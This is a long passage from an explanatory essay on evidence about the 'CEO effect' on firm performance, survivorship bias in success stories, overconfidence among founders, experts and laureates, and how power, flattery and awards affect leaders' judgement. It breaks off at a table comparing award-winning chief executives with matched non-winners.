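Researchers can avoid opinions by comparing companies' accounts under different chief executives. They mostly use return on assets, which is a year's profit divided by the value of what the company owns. They measure how widely returns differ by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and then split the variance into parts. This is called variance decomposition, and it usually goes in this order:

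1. Work out how much of the variance the calendar year explains, since most companies suffer in a recession.
2. Add the industry, since some industries are more profitable than others.
3. Add each company's own average over the whole period.
4. Add each chief executive's average. The extra variance that this explains is the "CEO effect".
5. Count the rest as unexplained.

If a company earns about 6% a year under each of three chief executives, they add nothing to the CEO effect. If it earns 9% under one, 6% under the next and 3% under the last, they add a lot.

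In 1972, the sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor published the first study of how much chief executives affect company performance. Among 167 American companies from 1946 to 1965, chief executives explained 14.5% of the variance in profit margins, according to a summary of the field in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014). Most later estimates fell between 10% and 20%.

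The estimated effect of chief executives depends heavily on the order in which the researcher enters the factors. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, report a CEO effect of 18% when chief executives are entered last and 53% when they are entered first. A good company and a company that has had several good chief executives look alike in the accounts, so whichever factor is entered first gets the credit for results that either could explain.

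#### Could it be chance?

In 2014 Markus Fitza asked what this method would find if chief executives made no difference. He kept the list of companies, industries and chief executives but replaced the real profits with random numbers. The real data gave a CEO effect of 17.7%, while the random data gave an average of 13.3% over 100 trials. Fitza concluded that a CEO effect of only 3.9% to 5.0% could be clearly distinguished from chance.

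Random numbers produce a CEO effect because most chief executives serve for only a few years, and the average of a few random numbers is rarely the same as the average of many. The size of this false effect is easy to predict. In pure noise, each additional average that a researcher fits explains about 1/n of the variance, where n is the number of yearly observations. Quigley and Graffin's version of the data had 20,348 observations, 1,399 companies and 3,627 chief executives. Adding the chief executives to the companies means fitting 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 more averages, and 2,228/20,348 is about 11%. Their own random trials gave 11.0%. (Fitza's figure was higher because it included people who had served for a single year.)

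Quigley and Graffin reply that Fitza subtracted too much. Random data are all noise, but in real data the year, industry and company explain a good part of the variance, which leaves less noise for the chief executives' averages to pick up. A standard correction for the number of averages cuts the CEO effect from 18% to 13% in the real data and to zero in the random data. They also used multilevel modelling, which allows for chance differences between averages over a few years, and found a CEO effect of 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data.

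This answers the objection about random yearly noise, but not the one about lasting luck. A new chief executive may benefit for years from a product developed under the previous one, or may inherit a problem, as Mary Barra did with General Motors' recall of faulty ignition switches. Quigley and Graffin admit that their method attributes the effects of such luck to whoever is in charge. They suggest that these effects probably cancel out over many chief executives, since luck can hide a distinctive performance as easily as create one.

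Lasting luck seems to increase the measured CEO effect. Good and bad luck cancel in an average, but the effect is a variance, and the variances of independent things add up. If ability alone would give chief executives' results a standard deviation of 3 points, and lasting luck adds an independent spread of 3 points, the total is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points. Luck would shrink the measured effect only if it tended to hurt the best chief executives and help the worst.

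Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, whatever the method. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, consider that conclusion unwarranted too.

#### Could it be larger?

Hambrick and Quigley think the usual methods give chief executives too little credit, and use IBM as an example. IBM's return on assets averaged −4.4% in the two years before Lou Gerstner took over in 1993, 5.2% under Gerstner, and 9.4% under the next chief executive, Sam Palmisano. The usual methods compare each chief executive with the company's average over the whole period, so Palmisano's good years lower Gerstner's rating. These methods place Gerstner, who is widely credited with saving IBM, in the bottom quarter of chief executives.

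Hambrick and Quigley instead compare a company's results under each chief executive with its condition when they started and with how other companies in the industry did during their tenure. This puts Gerstner in the top tenth and raises the estimate of the overall CEO effect to 38.5%. But a company that has just had two terrible years will often improve under anybody, because of regression to the mean, and this method credits the improvement to the chief executive. Chief executives also get the credit for any lasting strengths that don't show in the company's starting figures.

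Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, applied the same method to about seven times as much data and corrected for the number of averages. They still attribute about a third of the variance to chief executives, though the share is smaller in large companies and for long-serving executives.

| Estimate | Method | CEO effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lieberson and O'Connor | Chief executives entered last | 14.5% |
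| Fitza's 2014 paper | The same, before subtracting chance | 17.7% |
| Fitza's 2014 paper | The same, after subtracting chance | 3.9–5.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin | Multilevel modelling | 21.8% |
| Hambrick and Quigley | Comparison with the company's starting state | 38.5% |
| Keller and colleagues | The same, corrected for the number of averages | about 33% |

*Do CEOs actually matter?* (Diamond, 2026), a recent defence of the view that chief executives matter, cites a figure of 29% from Alison Mackey. That figure matches Mackey's result for 51 firms whose chief executives had led at least two companies. Companies are selective about whom they hire for a second such job, and Mackey's estimates for a broader sample were 12.9% and 23.8%, depending on the method.

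Diamond's claim that the answer depends on how much freedom the job allows is better supported. The head of a perfume company can launch products and change prices, while a regulator may set a public utility's prices and rate of return. Hambrick and Quigley's estimates of the chief executive's effect fit this, rising from 28% in industries that allow little freedom to 42% in those that allow a lot. Kleindienst, Haj Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *Does the CEO effect differ in times of crisis?*, report that Quigley and Hambrick (2015) found the effect rising from 10% to 20% in America over 60 years. So if Americans pay more attention to chief executives than they used to, some of that extra attention may be justified.

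#### The latest tests

A stricter test is whether knowing who runs a company helps a statistical model predict results that were not used to build it. A model can match past data closely by fitting random noise, which does not help it predict new data. In 2025 *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* applied this test to 1,245 firms and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years. Across almost 100 models, adding information about the chief executive to information about the firm did not substantially improve the predictions.

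This suggests that looking at who is in charge is a poor way to pick successful firms, but it does not show that chief executives have no influence. Even a real effect is hard to estimate from a few years of noisy results, and information about the firm may already reflect what its chief executive has done. *Contextualized CEO Effect*, a seminar paper, reports that text about chief executives' careers and their firms' circumstances explains a further 3.54% of the variance in unseen results, though some of that gain may come from the text about the firms.

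Another problem with all these studies is that boards don't appoint people at random. A thriving company can attract a better chief executive, and a company in trouble is more likely to dismiss the one it has. Studies of founders' deaths avoid much of this problem, since a death rarely depends on profits. Koren, Orbán and colleagues (2025), in *CEOs and firm performance*, used data on every company in Hungary from 1992 to 2022. They compared real changes of chief executive with fake ones, which they assigned at random to companies that had kept the same leadership, to measure how large an effect noise alone would produce. After allowing for that noise, they find that a better chief executive raises a firm's performance by 3% and a worse one lowers it by 2%. In their model, owners make the strategic decisions, so a founder who both owns and runs a company could make a larger difference.

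Other managers also deserve part of the credit. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle (2023), in *The relative importance of CEOS and non-CEOS over firm performance*, studied 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers. They found that the other managers had an important effect on performance, though a smaller one than the chief executives. Managers the chief executive had appointed had a larger effect than those already there, so an able leader may contribute partly by choosing good colleagues.

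#### What the percentages mean

A CEO effect of 20% means that chief executives account for a fifth of the variance in return on assets, not that they earned a fifth of the profit. Even a small share of the variance can be worth a lot of money. Quigley and Graffin's estimate implies that a chief executive one standard deviation above average adds about 3.7 percentage points to return on assets every year, compared with an average return of about 4.6% in their data. If the true share were only 5%, that chief executive would still add about 1.8 points, or $180 million a year at a company with $10 billion in assets. A board would be right to search hard for such a person even if Fitza's 2014 estimate is correct.

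But when a company's results are far above average, they suggest a leader who is less far above average. If chief executives account for 22% of the variance in results, the correlation between results and the chief executive's contribution is √0.22, or about 0.47. A company four standard deviations above average then suggests a leader only about 1.9 above. Suppose, as before, that ability at running an engineering company and ability at judging public spending correlate at 0.4. The leader's expected ability to judge public spending falls from 1.6 standard deviations above average to about 0.75, or from better than 95 people in 100 to better than 77. If chief executives account for only 5% of the variance, it falls to better than 64 in 100.

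These figures understate how much credit leaders with long records deserve, because the studies measure results one year at a time, and some of the luck in single years averages out over a decade or two.

### Why success stories mislead

The leaders people admire are also not a random sample, because people hear about the ones who won. Suppose 1,000 founders make five big bets each. Of these, 900 are ordinary and win each bet half the time, while 100 are skilled and win each bet 70% of the time. A newspaper then writes about everyone who won all five.

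Suppose 1,000 founders each make five bets. The 900 ordinary founders have a 50% chance of winning each bet, and the 100 skilled ones have a 70% chance. About 28 ordinary founders (900 × 0.5⁵) and 17 skilled ones (100 × 0.7⁵) will win all five. If a newspaper profiles everyone with a perfect record, about 37% of them will be skilled, compared with 10% of all founders. A perfect record is therefore evidence of skill, but most of the people in the newspaper are ordinary founders who got lucky, and each of them can tell a convincing story about how they did it.

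We would expect a founder with a perfect record to win the next bet about 57% of the time (0.37 × 0.7 + 0.63 × 0.5), compared with 52% for a founder picked at random. An investor would be glad of those five extra percentage points, but they don't justify treating someone as almost infallible.

Each further win multiplies the odds that a founder is skilled by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. After seven straight wins, a founder is more likely to be skilled than not, and after 14 the probability passes 90%. Few founders get to make that many large, separate bets. The newspaper also misses most of the skilled founders, since about 83 of the 100 lose at least once. Magazines that name a chief executive of the year choose from much the same group of recent winners.

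Even if many successful founders ignored their advisers, many who went bankrupt may have done so too. Nobody can tell from the successes alone whether ignoring advisers helps, hurts or makes no difference. The remedy is to look at everyone who made similar bets, including those who failed.

#### When the very best are not the most able

In this example more wins always mean more skill on average, but that is not always true elsewhere. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed this in their 2012 paper *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. They modelled players whose success in one round made success in the next more likely, with a stronger effect for some players than for others. The players most affected by early luck were the most likely to end up with extremely high or low scores. As a result, the players with the very highest scores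 were less able on average than those who scored slightly lower.

Suppose instead that 100 of the 900 ordinary founders stake everything on a single trend, so that their five bets all win or all lose together. Half of them, 50 people, now have a perfect record, along with 25 of the other 800 ordinary founders and the same 17 skilled founders as before. Only about 18% of the founders with perfect records are now skilled. Founders who staked everything on one trend can't win exactly four bets, so those with four wins are about 125 ordinary founders and 36 skilled ones. Because 22% of this group is skilled, a sensible investor would prefer a founder with one failure to a founder with none.

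Whether the top performers are the best depends on how people reach the top. They probably are where steady skill is enough, as it largely is in chess, but they may not be where success takes a gamble or an early advantage that grows. Gambles are common in business, and a first success brings money, staff and attention that make a second one easier. Musk, for example, put money from the sale of the payments company PayPal into both SpaceX and Tesla. Success in two such different industries is still much better evidence of ability than success in one, but it is weaker evidence than two unrelated successes would be.

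### Would someone else have done it?

Even a leader who was skilled and not just lucky might have been replaceable. Muthukrishna (2026), in *The 'lone genius' myth is wrong and it’s holding back your business*, argues that innovations come from a "collective brain", meaning the societies and networks in which people share knowledge. Inventors combine existing ideas, so once those ideas are available, several people are likely to find the same combination. For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus separately, and Alfred Russel Wallace worked out natural selection in 1858, a year before Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Muthukrishna concludes that leaders contribute most by connecting people who have different knowledge.

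The electric lamp is another such case, and so is the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. However, the list can't show what share of all discoveries were simultaneous, because it leaves out those that only one person made.

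Individuals can matter even when simultaneous discovery is common. Suppose that on average one person independently makes each possible discovery within a given decade, and that chance decides the exact number. Under a Poisson distribution, nobody makes the discovery in 37% of cases, exactly one person does in another 37%, and two or more do in 26%. About 42% of the discoveries that get made are therefore simultaneous, while the other 58% have a single discoverer. Without that person, the world would have had to wait at least until the next decade, and for a vaccine such a delay could lead to many deaths.

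Two people who make the same discovery may contribute different things. Darwin had spent some twenty years gathering evidence for natural selection, and Wallace later called his own book on the subject *Darwinism*. Mathematicians still write calculus largely in Leibniz's notation rather than Newton's. Muthukrishna says that any number of people could have had the success of today's best-known AI executives if they had got there first, but these examples don't support going that far. A scientific discovery is there for others to find, but running a company takes thousands of decisions over many years, and rivals who start with the same idea often fail.

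## Are exceptional people more overconfident than others?

A leader can deserve full credit for a success and still be overconfident. Many people assume that geniuses and founders are. Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by overconfidence. People can overrate their performance, their rank or their accuracy, and someone who overrates one may underrate another.

### Performance, rank and accuracy

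Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, give an example of each error. A student who got three quiz questions right but believes they got five has overrated their performance. A student who thinks they came top of the class when half the class did better has overrated their rank. To test for overrated accuracy, researchers ask people a question, such as how long the Nile is, and have them give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. Fewer than half of these ranges contain the right answer, when nine in ten should.

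Many experiments can't separate errors about accuracy from errors about performance, because someone who is too sure of each answer will also expect too high a score. In Dorst's *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, for example, 200 people answered two-choice questions with an average confidence of 75% and got 45% right. Random guessing would have got about 50% right, which suggests that the questions were unusually misleading.

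To separate the errors, Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 ten-question quizzes each and paid them for accurately estimating their own and other people's scores.

| Quizzes | Average score | Average score that people thought they had got |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 |

People overrated their performance on hard quizzes and underrated it on easy ones. When people compare themselves with others, however, they tend to think they are better at easy things, such as driving, and worse at hard things, such as juggling or riding a unicycle.

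Moore and Healy think both patterns arise because people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. Suppose a student expects the average score on a quiz to be 5, and then learns that she scored 9. Either she did unusually well or the quiz was easy. If she was as unsure about the quiz's difficulty as about her own standing, her best estimate of the average is now 7, halfway between 5 and 9. If the average was really 5, she is four points above it but thinks she is only two above. With a standard deviation of 2 points between students, she has beaten about 98 in 100 of them, but on her information she should guess about 79. If the quiz was so easy that everybody scored 9, the same reasoning makes her think she is two points ahead when she is level.

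A brilliant engineer may believe that their work is easy and that most colleagues could do it. A famous chief executive is less likely to keep believing this, because they constantly see how rivals are doing. But a board that relies on a leader's advice should worry more about whether the leader overrates their accuracy than about how they rank themselves against others. If the leader is 95% sure of claims that turn out to be true 70% of the time, it makes little difference whether they also think they are better than their competitors. People also overrate their accuracy more persistently than they overrate their performance or their rank. Moore and Healy found that the size of this error depended on how researchers asked the question, but they found hardly any studies in which people underrated their accuracy.

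### Feeling like an expert

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) tested whether experts are better than other people at noticing what they don't know. They asked people how familiar they were with terms in a field, some of which the researchers had made up. The invented biology terms included "meta-toxin" and "retroplex", and the writer Simon Oxenham reports that 92% of people claimed to be familiar with such terms.

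*Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015) describes research in which people who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of invented financial terms, whatever their actual knowledge. They might just have been showing off, so in another study the researchers warned some participants that part of the list was fake. The warning made people more cautious, but those who felt expert still overclaimed more than the rest. When the researchers gave some participants an easy quiz on American geography to make them feel knowledgeable, those participants claimed to know more places that don't exist.

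Fradera's title goes further than this evidence. The studies show that among people who know equally much, those who rate their own knowledge more highly overclaim more. They did not test whether leading specialists overclaim more than beginners do. The effect was also specific to each field. People who felt they knew biology, for example, overclaimed about biology in particular. We would therefore not expect a founder who feels expert only on rockets to bluff about budgets, unless success has made the founder feel expert on budgets too.

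Feeling expert might also make people less willing to listen. Ottati, Price and colleagues call this "earned dogmatism" in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* (2015), because they think social norms entitle experts to be closed-minded. In one of their experiments, described in Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field*, 50 people recruited online took either an easy or a hard test of general knowledge. An experiment with about 25 people in each group has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. For *Direct replications of Ottati et al. (2015)* (2018), Robert Calin-Jageman repeated some of the experiments and found the effect with some ways of making people feel expert but not with others.

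Earned dogmatism is probably real in some situations, but we can't assume that every success produces it. It can also be justified, as when a physicist refuses to spend an afternoon on a design for a perpetual motion machine.

### Intelligence and seeing one's own biases

Most people think they are less prone to bias than others are, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that people who did better on measures of thinking ability had, if anything, larger blind spots. They claimed only that ability does not shrink the blind spot. A New Yorker article took this to mean that clever people are more biased, but the forum post *the new yorker article on cognitive biases* points out that the three researchers had written that most biases are weaker in people with more cognitive ability.

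Later results conflicted, perhaps because the studies relied on self-reported university entrance scores. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, instead tested the reasoning of 653 adults in one experiment and 404 in another. Ability correlated only weakly with the size of the blind spot, at 0.20 both times. Someone two standard deviations above average in ability would be expected to have a blind spot only 0.4 standard deviations larger than average.

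Clever people's belief that they are less biased than others does not seem to come from knowing which mistakes they avoid. In the second experiment, people with more ability did show less bias on three of the six tasks. But people who claimed to resist a particular bias better than others actually showed less of it for only one of the six biases, the halo effect.

Mandel and colleagues also doubt that the blind spot is an error about oneself. In these studies, people first read that people in general show some bias, and then rate how much the average person shows it. They tend to agree with what they have just read, which does not describe them personally. In the first experiment, 74% rated the average respondent's bias above the middle of the scale, while 50% rated their own above it. If this explanation is right, the blind spot is weak evidence of arrogance in anyone, including clever people.

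A leader with a plan to defend is more likely to show myside bias, the habit of judging evidence and arguments in favour of one's own position. Stanovich (2013) reports that the size of this bias has very little relation to intelligence, so brilliant people are apparently no worse than others. But a board can't count on a leader's intelligence to protect it from one-sided arguments, and a clever leader may argue a bad case more persuasively.

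Experience doesn't seem to reduce overconfidence much either. Zvereva and Kozlov (*Biases in ecological research*, 2021) asked 301 ecologists how much bias affects their own studies and other people's. The gap between the two answers was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. Senior scientists were also more likely to say they knew about biases "very well", although they recognised fewer kinds. The survey compared different people at one time, so the difference between the groups may reflect better teaching of younger scientists more than any effect of seniority. Senior scientists may also run more careful studies, in which case some of their confidence is justified.

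### Do Nobel laureates go astray more often?

Linus Pauling's claims about vitamin C are a standard example of "Nobel disease", the supposed tendency of laureates to adopt strange beliefs. According to the podcast episode *The Nobel Disease* (Kean, 2025), laureates turn to things like homeopathy and AIDS denialism "surprisingly often". *Nobelists Gone Wild* (Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues, 2019) describes seven such laureates in detail and lists 14 more. Ivar Giaever, who won a physics prize for work on superconductors, called global warming a "new religion". Richard Smalley, who shared a chemistry prize for discovering a new form of carbon, said his scientific background made it clear that evolution could not have happened.

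To get on the list, a belief had to be highly implausible, rejected by virtually all experts and supported mostly by anecdotes. Lilienfeld and colleagues also looked for people who had held such beliefs firmly and for much of their careers. They admit that their criteria are fuzzy, and some of the entries are doubtful. J. J. Thomson, who discovered the electron, is listed because he was interested in psychic phenomena and belonged for 34 years to a society that investigated them. Egas Moniz is listed for promoting lobotomy as a treatment for mental illness, but he won the prize for that work, so the Nobel committee shared his error.

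Even a perfect list of laureates with strange beliefs would not show that laureates err more than other scientists. Basterfield, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2020), in *The Nobel Disease*, put the number of laureates in the natural sciences and medicine at more than 600, so 21 cases are at most 3.5% of them. Hansson (2020), discussing that article, arrives at 2.7% and thinks this is not especially high, given how widespread such ideas are in society. A comparison requires the base rate, which is the share of comparable scientists without a prize who hold equally strange beliefs. Laureates would be about three times as likely to hold such beliefs if the base rate were 1%, but much less likely if it were 10%. Lilienfeld and colleagues say that nobody knows whether laureates are more susceptible.

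Counting known cases of strange beliefs among laureates and other scientists would not be enough to show whether laureates are more prone to them, because people pay much more attention to laureates. Suppose that 10% of laureates and 10% of other senior scientists have a strange belief, but that journalists and biographers report 35% of the laureates' strange beliefs and only 1% of the others'. A researcher would then find 21 cases among 600 laureates and six among 6,000 other scientists. Laureates would look 35 times as prone to strange beliefs even though the true rates were equal. According to the encyclopaedia article *Nobel disease*, Paul Nurse, who shared the 2001 prize in medicine, noticed that journalists began to take him seriously on issues he knew little about.

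Age also complicates the comparison. Hansson cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks ageing scientists can become administrators, do mediocre work in their old field, or move into fields they haven't mastered, and that too many do the last. If he is right, a fair test would compare laureates with scientists of the same age. Something about exceptional people may still lead them astray. Lilienfeld and colleagues suggest that excessive openness to new ideas may be partly responsible, and such openness presumably also helps people make discoveries. The cases support their more modest conclusion that great scientific ability does not make anybody immune to nonsense.

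### Famous forecasters and good ones

Forecasting allows a better test, because researchers can ask everyone the same questions and check their answers against what happens. In Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), 284 experts whose work involved commenting or advising on politics and economics gave more than 80,000 probability estimates over about two decades. On average they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. They were about as accurate outside their own specialities as inside them.

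The experts whom the media consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Tetlock connects this with styles of thinking. Experts who explained everything with one big idea made worse forecasts than those who combined many small ones, but their bold stories make better television. So journalists may have chosen people who were already overconfident. Fame may also have made them more so, and we can't tell from a correlation which explanation is right. Pundits can become famous without being right, so the finding may not hold for surgeons or chess players, whose failures are easier to see.

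Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later led the Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. They picked out the most accurate 2% of their volunteers and called them superforecasters. This group scored well above the general population on intelligence tests and stayed ahead of other forecasters in later years. They were also well calibrated, meaning that events they thought 70% likely happened roughly 70% of the time.

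The scoring rule helps explain why. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the square of the gap between a forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters are both right 75% of the time, but one always claims to be 95% sure and the other 75% sure. The first will average about 0.23 and the second about 0.19. Overconfident people are therefore less likely to reach the top 2%, however much they know. Superforecasters are still a counterexample to the idea that exceptional ability has to come with overconfidence.

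### Founders

*Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) compared founders who still ran large American companies with chief executives whom boards had hired. The founders looked more overconfident on all four measures used.

| Measure | What founders did | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Used more optimistic language | Advertising, or a justified belief in the company |
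| Calls with investors about earnings | Used more optimistic language | Salesmanship, or a justified belief in the company |
| Earnings forecasts | More often forecast too much | A wish to keep the share price up |
| Stock options | More often held on to options for too long | Loyalty, or a wish to keep control |

A stock option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price. Once the market price is far above that, a cautious executive would usually cash in, since their salary and reputation already depend on the company. An executive who keeps the option probably expects the price to rise further.

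The forecasts are the best of these measures, because they can be compared with what the companies went on to earn. Optimistic language is an error only if things turn out worse than the founder said. Fahlenbrach (2009) found that shares in founder-led companies had done surprisingly well, and could not find a good explanation for the size of the gains. Outlook Business' *Disposable confidence* attributes a conflicting claim to Lee and colleagues, that investors don't notice founders' overconfidence and so overvalue their companies. Overvalued shares should do badly later. The two studies may both be right about different periods, but together they are a reason not to treat all of a founder's optimism as bias.

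Founders also seem to take more risks. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* reports this from a large survey of Chinese chief executives and proposes overconfidence as the reason. But people who judge the odds accurately can still take a risk because they enjoy it or because the prize is large enough.

Founders can be expected to be overconfident even if people in general are not, because people who overestimate their chances are more likely to start a company. Suppose that many people consider starting one and that each has a 20% chance of success. Their own estimates average 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If only those who put their chances at 30% or higher go ahead, about 16% of the group will become founders, and they will on average believe that they have a 35% chance. All of these founders are overconfident, although the group as a whole was unbiased.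 One in five will succeed and will probably see this as proof that they were right. Hired chief executives mostly take over existing companies, so they aren't selected in this way.

Much of the difference in overconfidence between exceptional groups comes from what their fields reward. Forecasting tournaments reward people for knowing how sure to be, while starting a company and appearing on television both favour overconfident people. There is fairly good evidence that founders and famous pundits are more overconfident than their peers, but no good evidence that exceptional people in general are. Still, most people overrate their accuracy, and a brilliant leader may do so too. Before relying on a leader's confidence, it helps to check how often the leader has been right when equally sure.

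## What do praise and power do to a leader's judgement?

Founders and famous pundits may have been overconfident before anyone admired them. But success also leads other people to give leaders power, agree with them more readily and award them prizes, and any of these could make a sensible person overconfident. To find out whether they do, researchers have to separate the effects of this treatment from what the leaders were already like. This is easiest with power, because experimenters can make randomly chosen people feel powerful.

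### Power and advice

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 126 undergraduates estimated the tuition fees of seven American universities. Some then wrote about a time they had power over others, and the rest about a time they lacked it. They all rated their confidence in their estimates, then saw another student's answers and could revise their own.

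The researchers measured how far each student moved towards the other student's figure. A student who first guessed $30,000, saw a guess of $40,000 and settled on $32,000 would have moved a fifth of the way, giving the advice a weight of 0.2. Students who had written about having power gave the other student's guess an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the rest. They were also more confident in their first estimates (3.8 against 3.2 on a scale that ran to about seven), although these were no more accurate.

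The powerful group's final answers missed the true fees by $10,015 on average, and the other group's by $8,748. If power made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in 12, so it isn't firm evidence on its own. Comparing the students' answers with the average of the two guesses gives a clearer result. Always taking that average would have made the powerful group's error $1,542 smaller, and the other group's only $498 smaller.

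In another of the experiments, 254 adults estimated the value of coins in jars after writing about having power, lacking power or their recent meals. Those who wrote about meals gave advice a weight of 0.26, close to the 0.28 of those who wrote about lacking power. Those who wrote about having power gave it 0.19. So feeling powerful seems to have made people give advice less weight, while feeling powerless seems to have had little effect.

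Giving advice little weight is sometimes reasonable. If two people's errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight to give the adviser is a²/(a² + b²), where a is the typical size of one's own error and b that of the adviser's. For two equally good guessers this is 0.5. For a leader whose errors are half the size of the adviser's it is 0.2, almost exactly the weight the powerful students gave. A brilliant engineer who gives a weight of 0.2 to other people's advice on engineering may therefore be behaving sensibly.

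Giving advice a weight of 0.2 becomes a problem when the engineer is deciding on a subject where the adviser is the better judge. If the engineer's errors are twice the size of the adviser's, the advice should get a weight of 0.8. If the engineer still gives it 0.2, the resulting errors will be about 80% larger than necessary.

The evidence from real workplaces is weaker. See and colleagues asked 208 people who were about to start business school to rate their own power at work, and asked their co-workers how open each person was to advice. The two ratings correlated at −0.09, which could easily be chance. A clear link appeared only after the researchers adjusted for gender, how long the co-workers had known the person, and whether they thought the person was a good leader. The last adjustment is debatable, since people may call someone a good leader partly because that person listens.

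Writing for a few minutes is also very different from running a company for ten years. Real power may have a much larger effect, or it may have a smaller one because a leader who ignores good advice sometimes suffers the consequences and can learn from them.

### Flattery

Powerful people also hear more praise, and some of it is ingratiation, meaning flattery or agreement that people feign or exaggerate to win favour. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, tried to measure how much ingratiation chief executives receive and how it affects them. In January 2001 they surveyed the chief executives of 1,350 American companies with sales over $100 million, and 572 replied. They also surveyed 7,683 managers and directors who dealt with these chief executives, and 3,135 replied. The main analysis covers 451 chief executives, all of whom stayed in their jobs for at least three more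 years.

On average, managers and directors admitted exaggerating a compliment about the chief executive's strategic insight 3.64 times in the past year, and expressing agreement with a strategic opinion they did not fully share 3.31 times. The researchers had identified about 13 such people for each chief executive who replied. If those who did not answer the survey behaved like those who did, a typical chief executive heard roughly 90 of these remarks a year, or nearly two a week.

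Much of this flattery consists of leaving things out. One manager recalled praising a chief executive for leading his company through a difficult period. Industry conditions had been improving and might have been the main reason for the recovery, "but I didn't mention that", the manager said. A chief executive who hears such praise learns to take credit for luck, which is hard to separate from skill even when colleagues are honest.

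Park and colleagues trace a path from status to dismissal:

1. High status attracts flattery. They measured status by things like board seats, elite education and membership of exclusive clubs, and it correlated with flattery at 0.31. The link was stronger when the people around the chief executive had low status themselves.
2. Flattery goes with inflated self-ratings. Chief executives compared their own judgement and leadership with those of their peers, and colleagues answered the same questions about them. The gap between the two ratings correlated with flattery at 0.24.
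3. Inflated self-ratings go with less change of strategy over the next two years (a correlation of −0.26), especially when the company has been doing worse than its competitors. Strategy here means how much the company spends on things like advertising, research and plant, how much it borrows, and how widely its products range.
4. Companies that change less go on doing badly, and their boards are then more likely to dismiss the chief executive.

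The first three links are modest. One standard deviation more flattery goes with a self-rating gap about a quarter of a standard deviation larger. At companies with poor results, one standard deviation more flattery raised the likelihood of dismissal by an estimated 64%. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 such chief executives would otherwise be dismissed, about 16 would be dismissed with the extra flattery.

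The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so something else might explain the pattern. For 313 chief executives they also had self-ratings from the year before, and the results held when they took these into account. This makes it less likely that overconfident people simply attract flatterers. Colleagues rated the flattered chief executives no lower than the rest, which suggests that people were not just flattering weak leaders. Flattered chief executives also heard about problems as often as others did, so flatterers do not seem to have hidden bad news from them. If that is right, these chief executives knew things were going badly and still did not blame their strategy.

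The correlations raise a doubt about the second and third links. If flattery discouraged change only by inflating self-ratings, we would expect flattery and change to correlate at about 0.24 × −0.26, or −0.06, in the simplest model, but the correlation was −0.29. Imprecise measurement of self-ratings may explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. Flattery might make chief executives think better of their strategy without making them think better of themselves. Or a chief executive with a secure position might attract flatterers and also feel little pressure to change anything. The survey is stronger evidence that flattered leaders stick to failing strategies than that they do so out of vanity.

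In Boyer's *Warning to CEOs*, Ithai Stern, one of the three researchers, advises chief executives to seek out candid people who don't depend on them for a job. This may not be enough. For most chief executives in the survey, subordinates were only a small part of the group that might flatter them, and most of the flattery came from managers and directors at other companies, who did not need a job from the chief executive but might want a recommendation for a board seat.

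Leaders who believe flatterers can also lose other people's respect. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports 13 studies with 4,612 participants. When people saw a leader grant favours to a flatterer, they often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery, and this affected their views of the leader's competence and the organisation's fairness.

### What happens after a prize

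Magazine awards for chief executives are public praise with a known date, so researchers can compare a company before and after the award. Regression to the mean complicates this comparison, because magazines give awards to people who have just had extremely good results.

Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Superstar CEOs*, dealt with this by finding people who could just as well have won. They collected awards from *Business Week*, *Forbes* and other publications, and proceeded as follows:

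1. They estimated each chief executive's chance of winning a given award from the company's size, industry, valuation and recent share returns, and from the chief executive's age, sex and time in the job.
2. They matched each of 264 award winners with the non-winner whose estimated chance was closest.
3. They compared what happened to the two groups over the next three years.

Both groups had performed similarly well, so both should fall back by a similar amount. Any extra decline among the winners needs another explanation.

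| Change after the award | Winners | Matched non-winners | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share returns over three years, compared with a forecast | −61% | −35% | −26 points |
| Return on assets over three years | −4.0 points | −1.7 points | −2.3 points |
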